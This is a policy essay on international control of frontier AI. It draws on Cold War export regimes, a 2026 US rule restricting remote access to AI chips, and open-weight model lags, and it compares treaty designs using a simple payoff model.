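COCOM never limited the weapons of its own members. Britain and France built nuclear arsenals inside the Western bloc, and the United States built thousands of warheads. The superpowers limited their own arsenals through direct agreements with each other, such as the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) accords of 1972, which they negotiated while COCOM's embargo was in force.

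### Why Moscow joined the nuclear suppliers

The two superpowers also coordinated their exports in one field, nuclear technology. India's nuclear test of May 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year seven suppliers met in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which by 1978 had 15 members and had published guidelines.

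Under the guidelines, a buyer of listed nuclear items had to promise not to use them for explosives and to accept IAEA inspection of them. Suppliers also agreed to show restraint in supplying plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, the two routes to a bomb.

Rivals could agree on this for several reasons. As with the NPT, neither superpower wanted more nuclear states. The rules applied to what suppliers sold to others, so neither had to give up a weapon or let the other inspect its arsenal. Without a common rule, a government that demanded inspections could lose a reactor contract to one that did not. Few countries could build the equipment, so an agreement among a small group could cover most of the market.

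The Nuclear Suppliers Group had serious gaps, largely because some suppliers did not belong to it. China, which did not join until 2004, helped Pakistan's weapons programme. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan bought parts for his country's enrichment plant from private firms, many of them European. The members did not meet between 1978 and 1991. Still, France cancelled sales of plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan in the 1970s, chiefly under American pressure, and the group's guidelines made such deals harder to repeat.

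Washington and Beijing could perhaps agree not to export a few kinds of AI that neither wants anyone else to have, such as systems built to attack power grids. They are unlikely to agree to withhold AI in general, because each is trying to sell its own AI to its partners.

### Getting round a Russian veto

When COCOM ended, its members wanted a regime that included their former adversaries. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members set common lists of controlled items by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale, so none can veto another's exports as COCOM members could.

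Wassenaar's members still need Russia's consent to change the lists, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 Russia has blocked many of the updates that Western governments wanted. Those governments responded by adopting the blocked controls in their own national laws. In September 2024 the United States restricted exports of quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking technology, exempting countries with equivalent rules. Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and several others introduced similar controls around the same time. A year later the EU added items to its common list that Wassenaar had failed to adopt.

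This workaround shows that a bloc can act together without a treaty or even a meeting place. It was possible only because few countries make the goods and those countries already agreed. China makes some of the same goods and took no part, so the allies could withhold their own products from a buyer but could not stop a Chinese firm from supplying it. The two vetoes in the MIRI draft would allow the same kind of obstruction that made the workaround necessary.

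### The American chip rule of November 2026

The latest American controls target a gap much like the one that COCOM had with neutral states. Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, but they could rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

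On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, released a rule to stop this, and it took effect three days later. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies if the centre's customers are companies from Russia, Iran or other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American measure of chip power, equal to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

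The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre needs new authorisation if it later starts serving restricted customers above the limit. Centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the supplier files the required paperwork.

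A threshold of 750 chips would still allow substantial AI training. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip performance, 750 H100s at half capacity would reach 10²⁴ operations, the draft's ceiling for any training run, in about 15 days. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which the same chips could perform in about three months. A Chinese company could also rent from several unconnected centres. The MIRI draft would require monitoring from 16 chips upwards.

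American officials want to hold back China's developers and have not tried to cap training in general. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes their stated aim of making it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. Companies from the United States, Japan or France may train as much as they like.

The rule also applies to members of the American group. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the end user is an American company, because the chips might be diverted. Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting technology the day before BIS released the rule. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are founders of WAICO. BIS has thus sorted countries by how likely their chips are to leak, and the result matches neither group's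 membership.

Much of this stems from a suspected leak through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American investigators have been examining since 2024 whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed action against the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. COCOM's members also let diplomacy soften enforcement. The ETV Bharat report also mentions Senate bills that would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

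Washington has meanwhile relaxed some of its own controls. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. China may now buy the H200, a somewhat older Nvidia chip, under licence. According to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said few orders had come because China was building up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

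### What happens when the other bloc publishes its models?

Customs officers had some chance of stopping a milling machine at a border, but an open-weight model crosses borders as a download. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The November rule also removed the American export control on model weights, the trained settings that make a model work. The Biden administration had written that control for closed models, and it did not cover weights that a developer had already published. BIS had never enforced it.

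In 2026, two research bodies measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, an American research institute, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Epoch AI also published a cyber measurement in October.

| Date (2026) | Source | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
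|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months on average |
| July | AISI | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| October | Epoch AI | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

The July figure in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes from comparing GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier American models. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because the test uses few simulated networks. In 2025, AISI found a gap of six to ten months.

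The gap could widen again. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed American models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber skills. According to The Decoder, a joint British and American evaluation found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests for help with attacks.

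The lag between American and Chinese models is only a few months, which limits what either bloc can achieve alone. Suppose the American bloc decides that a model able to break into banks' computer systems should never be sold to the public, and every American laboratory complies. If a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model six months later, a criminal in the United States or Japan can download it and strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. American chip controls would hardly matter, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

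The American rule would still have given banks six months to repair their software. AISI treats this lag as preparation time for defenders, and it is probably the main benefit of one-sided limits on misuse. The same problem would arise in reverse if China restricted its models, because OpenAI, Google and Meta also publish some of theirs.

The lag is a poorer guide to what would happen if one bloc stopped training altogether. Chinese developers learn from published American research, and some may train on the output of American models. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers might progress more slowly after catching up.

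### China begins to restrict its own models

By late 2026 Beijing no longer treated openness as an unqualified good. In August, Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) argued that the Chinese government puts equal emphasis on development and security and had not yet settled how to balance them. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters had to start registering transfers of these technologies at once, before the rules were final.

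*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds that include 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models. Kimi K2.5 would be far below the computing threshold. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times) reports that Kimi K3 meets the parameter threshold and that open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Other open-source exports could get automatic licences. If the ministry granted these freely, much of the current flow of Chinese models would continue.

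A draft rule would ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Chinese companies changed their behaviour while the rule was still a draft. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest flagship model and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their latest models' ability to attack computer systems. American companies had already restricted access to their most capable cyber models.

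Both countries' companies were therefore holding back similar abilities without any agreement. Beijing has its own reasons for restraint, since hackers can use a published Chinese model against Chinese targets. This parallel restraint is easy because no country has to recognise another's privilege, but it is also fragile. A company that loses customers to a less careful foreign rival will press its government to relax the rules, and neither government can easily check which abilities the other's companies have really removed.

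### Fewer holders, slower holders, less misuse

Two blocs would help to different degrees with three goals that people often treat as one: keeping frontier AI to a few powers, slowing the powers that already have it, and preventing criminals or terrorists from using it.

Two rival blocs could do most to keep the number of holders of frontier AI small. Hardly any country can assemble a frontier-scale cluster without American chips, since China has few to spare. If the United States and China both refused to equip new frontier projects, very few could go ahead. At present, neither is trying to do this. When BIS described its November rule, it also stated a commitment to promote "the global adoption of American technology". If either country began refusing its partners, a rejected government could ask the other bloc for chips or download its models, a threat that Washington seldom faced from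 its COCOM allies.

Two blocs would do little to slow the United States or China. American controls have probably slowed China, though its leading open models were only months behind in 2026, and China has no comparable hold on American chip supplies. Nothing in the arrangement slows the United States. The controls may even speed up both sides, since each government can point to the other's progress as a reason to hurry. A bloc could in theory cap training by its own members, but it would have to trust a rival it could not inspect. MIRI estimates that if the United States halted, it would lose its lead in about six months.

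Two rival blocs could partly restrain misuse. Each can test its own models before release, monitor who uses them and cut off attackers. These measures already cover the many people who rely on commercial services, but not anyone who can run a published model of similar ability. If both blocs set limits at about the same level, they would close much of that gap, even without a signed agreement between the two governments.

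### The case for two blocs as a first stage

Blocs could still help prepare for a better arrangement. An agreement on frontier AI would need records of where chips are, data centres that know their customers and officials who can spot a false declaration. The November rule forces data centres and exporters to adopt some of these practices. Each holder would also learn how to reassure its own allies, as the United States did with West Germany before West Germany signed the NPT. All of this could begin before the two powers trust each other, which could take years.

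The embargo's history gives this argument some support. COCOM did not prevent the United States and the Soviet Union from agreeing to limit missiles or from writing common rules for nuclear exports. Russia later joined Wassenaar, COCOM's successor.

But COCOM lasted more than 40 years, and Wassenaar replaced it only after its target, the Soviet Union, had collapsed, not through negotiation with that target. A few years of similar rivalry could matter far more in AI, where a six-month lead is large. Controls also lose force as the target learns to do without the goods, and weak Chinese demand for the H200 may be an early sign of this. If China can eventually make enough advanced chips for itself, Washington will have given up its best bargaining asset without getting any limit on Chinese training in return.

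The monitoring system may also be hard to share. Washington collects chip records partly to find Chinese customers, and data-centre owners in Malaysia may not want the same records to go to a joint body that includes Chinese officials. A bloc designed as a first stage would need at least two things that today's controls lack. Its members, including its holder, would have to limit their own training as well as their exports, and they would have to publish enough about those limits for the other side to check them. So far neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed either step.

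## When does divided acceptance rule out a single agreement?

Settling for two blocs makes sense only if a single agreement is out of reach. The simplest argument that it is out of reach starts from three premises:

1. An agreement on frontier AI can work only if partners of the United States and partners of China both join it.
2. American allies will not recognise China as a privileged holder.
3. China's partners will not recognise the United States as one.

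Divided acceptance rules out a single agreement only under a fourth premise, that joining the agreement means recognising the rival. A Japanese government that would never recognise a Chinese privilege could still join a treaty that grants China none. The fourth premise is the easiest of the four to change, because it depends on what negotiators write.

The fourth premise is true of the MIRI draft, whose parties accept both powers' vetoes when they ratify, but barely true of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. That treaty bans the same tests for every party but gives the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union a veto over amendments. More than 100 states joined, and few seem to have regarded the veto as an endorsement of Soviet or American rank. China and France, which still wanted to test in the atmosphere, refused to join.

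The first premise is probably too strong. In a reply to critics, MIRI argues that a halt could hold without some countries if its members controlled AI chips, the factories that make them and the cloud services that rent them out. Outsiders would have too few chips for a frontier training run, and those they had would wear out. MIRI concedes that outsiders could still do damage, because a few leading researchers might move to their countries and better algorithms could gradually reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs.

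On this view, an agreement could survive without Laos or Serbia but not without the countries that make or own the chips. Outside the United States and China, the makers are mainly in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, all politically closer to the United States than to China. An American ally's refusal to accept China as a holder would therefore usually do more harm to the agreement than a Chinese partner's refusal to accept the United States. Russia is the main exception, because nobody could easily force it to comply.

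Under the second and third premises, a government either grants recognition or withholds it, whatever it gets in return. But West Germany and Japan recognised a rival's nuclear status after long bargaining over the terms. It makes more sense to ask what a state would give up by granting recognition and what it would gain by joining the agreement.

### A worked example

A state deciding whether to join an agreement can weigh four things:

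- **S**, the safety it gains because the agreement binds others.
- **G**, what its patron offers it for joining, such as chips, models or protection.
- **F**, the cost of forgoing frontier AI.
- **E**, the cost of endorsing the rival.

Its net gain is S + G − F − E, and staying out of every agreement counts as zero. The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities, which would differ from state to state.

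Suppose G is 3 and F is 4. A single text that names the United States and China as holders binds both blocs, so S is 5, but E is also 5. A bloc agreement binds only the patron's side, so S is 2 and E is 0. A single text that names no holder gives an S of 5 and an E of 1 if the other bloc joins, but S falls to 2 if it stays out.

| What the state signs | Basic case | Distrusted patron (G = 0) | Unnamed privilege is plain to see (E = 5) |
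|---|---|---|---|
| Single text naming both holders | 5 + 3 − 4 − 5 = −1 | −4 | −1 |
| Bloc agreement | 2 + 3 − 4 − 0 = 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Single text naming no holder, other bloc joins | 5 + 3 − 4 − 1 = 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Single text naming no holder, other bloc stays out | 2 + 3 − 4 − 1 = 0 | −3 | −4 |

In the basic case, the state refuses the text that names both holders and accepts a bloc agreement. It would do better under the text that names nobody, but only if the other bloc joins too. If both blocs have the same payoffs, two outcomes are stable. When both have joined the text that names nobody, each gets 3 and would get 1 by switching to a bloc agreement. When both have bloc agreements, each gets 1 and would get 0 by joining that text alone. Two rival blocs could therefore last even though everyone in them would prefer the single agreement.

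The outcome depends on what states expect the other bloc to do. If a state thinks the other bloc will join with probability *p*, the single text is worth 3*p* on average, which is more than the bloc agreement is worth when *p* is above one third. A suitable clause on entry into force could remove most of the risk. The NPT took effect only after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. With a similar condition, a state could sign the single text and fall back on its bloc agreement if the other bloc did not join.

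A state gets the same offers from its patron, and loses the same amount by forgoing frontier AI, whether it signs a single text that names both holders or a bloc agreement. So it prefers the single text only if the extra safety, here 5 − 2 = 3, is greater than E, its loss from endorsing the rival. If E were 3.5, the state would gain 0.5 from the single text and would sign it if nothing else were on offer, but it would choose the bloc agreement if it could. A patron that wants a universal treaty should therefore avoid offering its allies the same rewards for a smaller one.

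Distrust of the patron changes the results more than the rival does. With G at 0, the bloc agreement gives −2, and even the unnamed text gives only 0. No wording about China would by itself persuade a state that expects nothing from Washington to join. An American ally would be in this position if it concluded from the June 2026 order to Anthropic that its access to American models was worthless.

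In the last column, the agreement doesn't name the privileged countries, but everyone can see which they are. E therefore stays at 5, the version without names is worth no more than the version with them, and the bloc agreement is worth more than either. Leaving out the names helps only if it changes how governments and voters see the agreement, or what the holders can do under it.

The example also assumes that a state gets S only by joining. But a small state could stay outside a treaty that everyone else had signed and still benefit from the safety it provides. The assumption is more reasonable for a country like the Netherlands, whose absence might persuade others to leave, or for a whole bloc deciding together. For small states, the rewards for joining and the penalties for staying out would matter more than S.

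### What formal models add

Whether S is 5 or 2 depends mainly on whether the United States and China would stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this choice in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where two states each either pause or race towards superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys. Their results also depend on the gap between the two states' capabilities, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

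Each state in the model has two thresholds. Above one, the cost of losing control is high enough for it to pause if its rival pauses. Above the other, it would pause even if the rival raced. The combinations produce four situations:

- Both states pause because racing looks suicidal.
- Both states race because they fear the rival's lead more than a catastrophe.
- Both would rather pause together, but neither wants to pause alone.
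- The leader pauses while the state behind sees a chance to overtake it.

The third situation, like the basic case in the worked example, has two stable outcomes, and expectations decide between them. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller winner's advantage and more uncertainty about superintelligence both make a pause easier, and that the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level. Their main conclusion is that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest, but their model is less encouraging for the present because American and Chinese AI systems are only months apart.

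The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, cites expert statements and opinion polls as evidence that people now think losing control would be more harmful than they used to. Polls are weak evidence of how harmful Trump or Xi thinks it would be. The model also leaves out other countries, because computing power and talent are so concentrated in the leading powers.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses an even simpler model, with "two major states or blocs" as players. It assumes that good-faith cooperation would preserve the rough balance of power and avoid the major risks, but that the first side to defect would gain some advantage. An agreement that relies only on verification could become unstable if a party could suddenly break out of it. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are devices built into AI chips to enforce agreed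 limits, would make a sudden breakout harder.

Both models help explain when the holders would restrain themselves, but they cannot show when Japan or Kazakhstan would go along, because each bloc acts as a single player in them.

### Ways to change the sum

An agreement's designers can try to lower E, raise S, or both. Five designs worth comparing differ in whom a forgoing state has to recognise and in what would have to happen for that state to become much safer.

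| Design | Whom a forgoing state recognises | What the extra safety depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that also bind the holders | Both, if they control the rules | Both holders actually stopping |
| A status set by date or threshold | Both, without naming them | The other bloc joining |
| Two bloc agreements and a US–China agreement | Its patron only | The two holders keeping their agreement |
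| A US-led project with a chip agreement | The United States only | A later agreement with China |
| A coalition of other states | Neither | Its pressure working on both holders |

### Limits that bind the holders too

A treaty that stops the holders as well as everyone else would raise S most directly, because American and Chinese companies build most of the systems that others fear. Other countries would also lose less by forgoing frontier AI, since the holders could not pull further ahead. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) presents its proposed agreement this way, comparing it to a military alliance between rivals against a common enemy and contrasting it with non-proliferation, which mainly keeps a technology out of the wrong hands. Churchill, for example, did not have to approve of Soviet rule for Britain and the Soviet Union to fight Germany together.

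The comparison suggests how E might fall. A government that joined an emergency alliance with China would be saying that the danger was worse than China, which is easier to defend at home than saying that China deserves a veto. But the wartime alliance also left a lasting hierarchy, since the main Allies became the permanent members of the UN Security Council and still hold vetoes more than 80 years after the war. States that forgo frontier AI would have reason to ask when the holders' emergency powers would end.

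MIRI acknowledges that critics could call the AI threat unclear, not really external, or impossible to defeat. It expects the threat to become clearer with time. In the scenario for an agreement that it considers plausible, either the United States or China is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Neither government has said anything close to this.

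A holder could also restrict its own AI development before any agreement. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and seek an international ban. This would show allies and rivals that Washington was not reserving the technology for itself. MIRI estimates, though, that the United States would lose its lead in about six months if it halted alone, so Washington would have to use that time to negotiate.

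Even if the rules bind the holders, the question of who controls those rules remains. Scher and colleagues expect that any new members of the Executive Council might be states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Giving the Netherlands or Japan a seat would reduce what those governments had to concede, but Scher and colleagues also argue that having few parties keeps the agreement responsive. Under a consensus rule, each new member would also gain a veto. A compromise might give other states votes on budgets, access to models and the appointment of inspectors, and leave the training limits to the treaty itself.

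### A status defined by date or threshold

The NPT identifies the nuclear powers by a cut-off date for tests, not by name. An AI treaty could similarly give special duties and powers to any state in which a developer had trained a model above a certain size before a set date.

Negotiators would find it difficult to choose a threshold that included only the United States and China. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would probably have excluded China in 2025. One low enough to include DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, would come very close to including Falcon 180B, which the United Arab Emirates released in 2023. Falcon's size and training data imply about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Negotiators would have to adjust the threshold until it produced the result they wanted, and governments would notice.

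If the threshold stayed open to newcomers, it would also encourage states to earn a seat by training large models, which is what the treaty is meant to prevent. A fixed cutoff date avoids this but permanently excludes countries that develop later, which is one of India's complaints about the NPT.

A less rigid model is the IAEA's board, which reserves some seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology and decides each year which members those are. A similar rule for AI might produce a council of eight or ten states. China's seat would depend on its capabilities, so it could in principle lose it. Japan would find that easier to accept than a permanent Chinese seat, but Washington and Beijing would probably see it as a loss of control.

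The power attached to the status matters most, however. The test-ban treaty's veto over amendments rarely affects anyone, but a veto over the sale of Dutch machines to Japan would affect Japanese companies every year and would be no less intrusive if the text didn't name China. An unnamed status could bring E close to 1 if it carried few rights over other countries, but with the powers in the MIRI draft, E would probably stay near 5.

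### Two bloc agreements and one between the holders

In this design, each state that forgoes frontier AI would sign only with its patron, and the United States and China would make a separate agreement holding both blocs to the same limits. Japan, for example, would accept American inspectors, and Cambodia would accept Chinese ones. In the worked example, S is 5 and E is 0, so the net gain is 4, more than any option in the table. If the American–Chinese agreement collapsed, S would fall to 2, and the bloc agreement would still be worth 1 to the state.

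In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue for the bilateral part on the grounds that Chinese AI will become very powerful even if export controls delay it, and that the Trump administration's transactional style might make a narrow deal on shared dangers easier. During the Cold War, the two superpowers signed arms control treaties and supported non-proliferation while competing to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries. Brundage and Werner also recommend studying the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

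There is also a small precedent for rival forums endorsing the same rules. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that a group of experts at the United Nations agreed in 2015 on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. After the group deadlocked, the General Assembly created two processes in 2018, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States, and both reaffirmed the norms in 2021. But the norms were voluntary and predated the split, so the example is weak evidence about whether rivals would write binding limits in parallel.

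So far the bilateral part hardly exists. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that the emergency channel the two governments had discussed in September was not yet working, and that warnings still relied on contacts between senior officials. A more basic difficulty, according to the Tribune, is that the United States and China have no shared definition of an AI incident. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident was.

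Monitoring could also bring back the endorsement problem. China would want evidence that Japanese data centres were keeping to the limits. If Washington passed on Japanese records, Tokyo would face much the same objection as under a single treaty, but with less say over what China received. Chips that enforced the limits themselves might reduce the need to share records, but they would have to come from suppliers both sides trusted or contain parts both sides could check.

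The design also works badly for states with two patrons or none. In Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, the State Department says that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a competing vision. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls such countries "swing countries", whose choices give them some bargaining power. Under a two-part system, Kazakhstan would be asked to choose between its chip supplier and its large neighbour. India and Brazil might refuse both inspectors.

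Finally, states that gave up frontier AI would depend on a bargain they had not signed. The holders could relax the limits together or trade away an ally's interests. Allies could ask for consultation rights like those in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, and a clause could release them from their promises if the holders broke theirs. Some would still fear that neither holder would admit to a breach that suited both.

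### An "NPT for AI" beside an allied project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an arrangement led by one power that could later lead to agreements with its rival. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes three international institutions that would support one another:

- An International AI Agency would develop safety standards and monitor whether countries followed them, as the IAEA does for nuclear facilities.
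- A Secure Chips Agreement, his "NPT for AI", would stop its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that did not meet those standards.
- The United States, its allies and leading companies would build a joint project for the largest training runs.

The chip agreement would need only a few active members, since American, Taiwanese, Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies control most of the supply chain. It would begin with a registry of advanced chips and random audits. Later chips might contain security features, including one that prevents a large training run from starting until several parties approve it electronically. Belfield calls this "akin to distributing a veto", so it could reassure or alarm an ally depending on whose approval was required.

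The NPT comparison is misleading in one respect, because the NPT included both superpowers. Belfield expects that the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to chip controls and fears of espionage. He thinks a joint American–Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable. Because the design leaves China out, allies would not have to recognise it. In its first stages the design resembles COCOM, but with a condition that buyers could meet by regulating their AI properly.

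The joint project might be worth more to allies than the bloc agreement in the worked example. They would share its costs and use its models. Belfield compares it to the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which partners' level of access depends on their contributions. He doubts that the United States would accept majority voting or consensus, and expects it to make the main decisions after notifying or consulting the others. Allies could raise concerns and leave.

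Allies have some leverage over these terms. Belfield imagines them building a project without the Americans, using Dutch machines, East Asian factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France or Scandinavia. He considers this a distant second best, partly because Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. The threat might still persuade Washington to include its allies properly.

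He scores the allied project against a private and a purely national one on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. The scores are his own judgements, and he compares only Western projects, so they do not show how the allied project would compare with an agreement that included China.

Belfield sees three main risks in the chip agreement. It would encourage smuggling and attempts to do without the restricted chips. Countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the division between countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. China might also see the agreement as hostile, although he notes that it would offer a way to regain access to chips, unlike the export controls he was describing.

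He hopes that the project would eventually make an agreement with China easier. A project with many partners would have to share plans for its training runs internally, and could pass some of these to Beijing. China would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because the United States would struggle to persuade its allies to plan one secretly. The project could then become the main place for inspections like those in American–Russian arms treaties.

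The allied project could also make a wider agreement harder to reach. Belfield argues that a clear lead would let the project take its time over safety, but in Roussel and colleagues' model, the state behind may race precisely when the leader pauses, if it sees a small chance of overtaking. A generous project could also make its members less interested in a wider agreement. In the worked example, raising G from 3 to 5 for the bloc agreement alone lifts its value from 1 to 3, which equals the value of the single text that names nobody. Allies would then gain nothing by moving on to the universal agreement that the project was meant to prepare for.

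Since Belfield wrote, Trump has returned to office, revoked the American order on reporting large training runs that Belfield treated as a first step, and rejected international regulation. The chip controls remain, and the November 2026 rule does more to track who uses chips abroad. But that rule depends on whether a customer is Chinese, not on whether its country regulates AI safely. Without that second condition, Belfield's scheme would be only an embargo.

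### A coalition of the other states

Forgoing states could also refuse to recognise either holder. They would first bind themselves to limits on frontier AI, then use their markets and supplies to press both powers to accept the same limits. E would be close to 0, and the members would write the rules before the holders decided whether to join.

The idea has gained support since the Norwegian and Finnish Call in September. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) presents a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to require testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets, and to agree on red lines before the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027. LaForge and Orr count more than 30 leaders behind the Call, up from 22 at its launch. Canada's AI minister,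 Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries in a speech described in Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

Control over market access would put pressure on companies that want to sell in Europe or India. It would do less to stop a military programme or a model that a company kept for its own use, and it would have little effect on an open-weight model that people could download without buying it. The coalition would need to use the supply chain in these cases. Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory chips are essential to most advanced AI chips. A coalition that controlled all three could slow both powers within a few years, although existing chips would keep running.

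The worked example shows why few states would want to go first. Suppose a coalition binds its members but not the United States or China. S might then be only 1, and a patron that disliked the coalition would offer nothing, so the net gain is 1 + 0 − 4 − 0 = −3. If pressure from the coalition leads both powers to accept the limits, S rises to 5 and the net gain is 1. With these numbers, a state would need to be at least 75 per cent sure that both powers would accept for joining to be worthwhile.

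For a country with no prospect of training a frontier model, F might be 1 instead of 4. Such a country would lose nothing if the coalition failed and gain 4 if it succeeded. The states with the least to give up could therefore join most easily, but most of them have little that Washington or Beijing needs. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have the supplies that would make the coalition effective, and the first three depend on the United States for defence against a nuclear-armed neighbour.

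A minimum size for the coalition would protect the early members. Suppose the coalition's limits took effect only when members had a fifth of the world's output and a fifth of its people. The Call's original 20 countries and the rest of the EU have roughly a quarter of the world's output but only about a tenth of its population. India alone could close the gap, but it did not sign the Call.

Bilateral pressure would probably be the coalition's greatest weakness. The United States could press members one at a time, offering one a chip licence, threatening another with tariffs and reminding a third of the American troops stationed there. China could restrict imports from members or exports of rare minerals to them. Each government would weigh its losses from staying against the small effect its departure would have on the coalition. Sharing the cost of compensating members under pressure and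 penalising those that leave would help, but heavy penalties would also make governments more reluctant to join.

Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), considers smaller nations already "dangerously dependent" and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse. Forethought, a British research organisation, responds to the same weakness by proposing that middle powers bargain for access to American frontier AI and preserve their leverage by building things that powerful AI would need, such as factories, robots and semiconductors. It does not recommend that they build frontier systems. Middle powers would be accepting one privileged holder under this strategy, which would probably work better for Japan or Germany than for Kenya.

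It is also unclear how much the potential members have in common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that writing on these countries has mostly covered AI governance in general and neglected the rules they have adopted for general-purpose models. A coalition would need those rules to be similar enough for one test to satisfy all its members. Otherwise an American or Chinese company could choose the most lenient market, and the members would compete for its investment.

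The coalition could be useful without defeating both powers. Its members could prepare a text with limits, inspections and a fair council, and agree to join an American–Chinese deal only if it met certain conditions. Washington and Beijing would then have to weigh sharing some control against the difficulty of enforcing a deal on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. This would be much less demanding for the members than an embargo, since they would have to resist pressure only when the two powers wanted their signatures.
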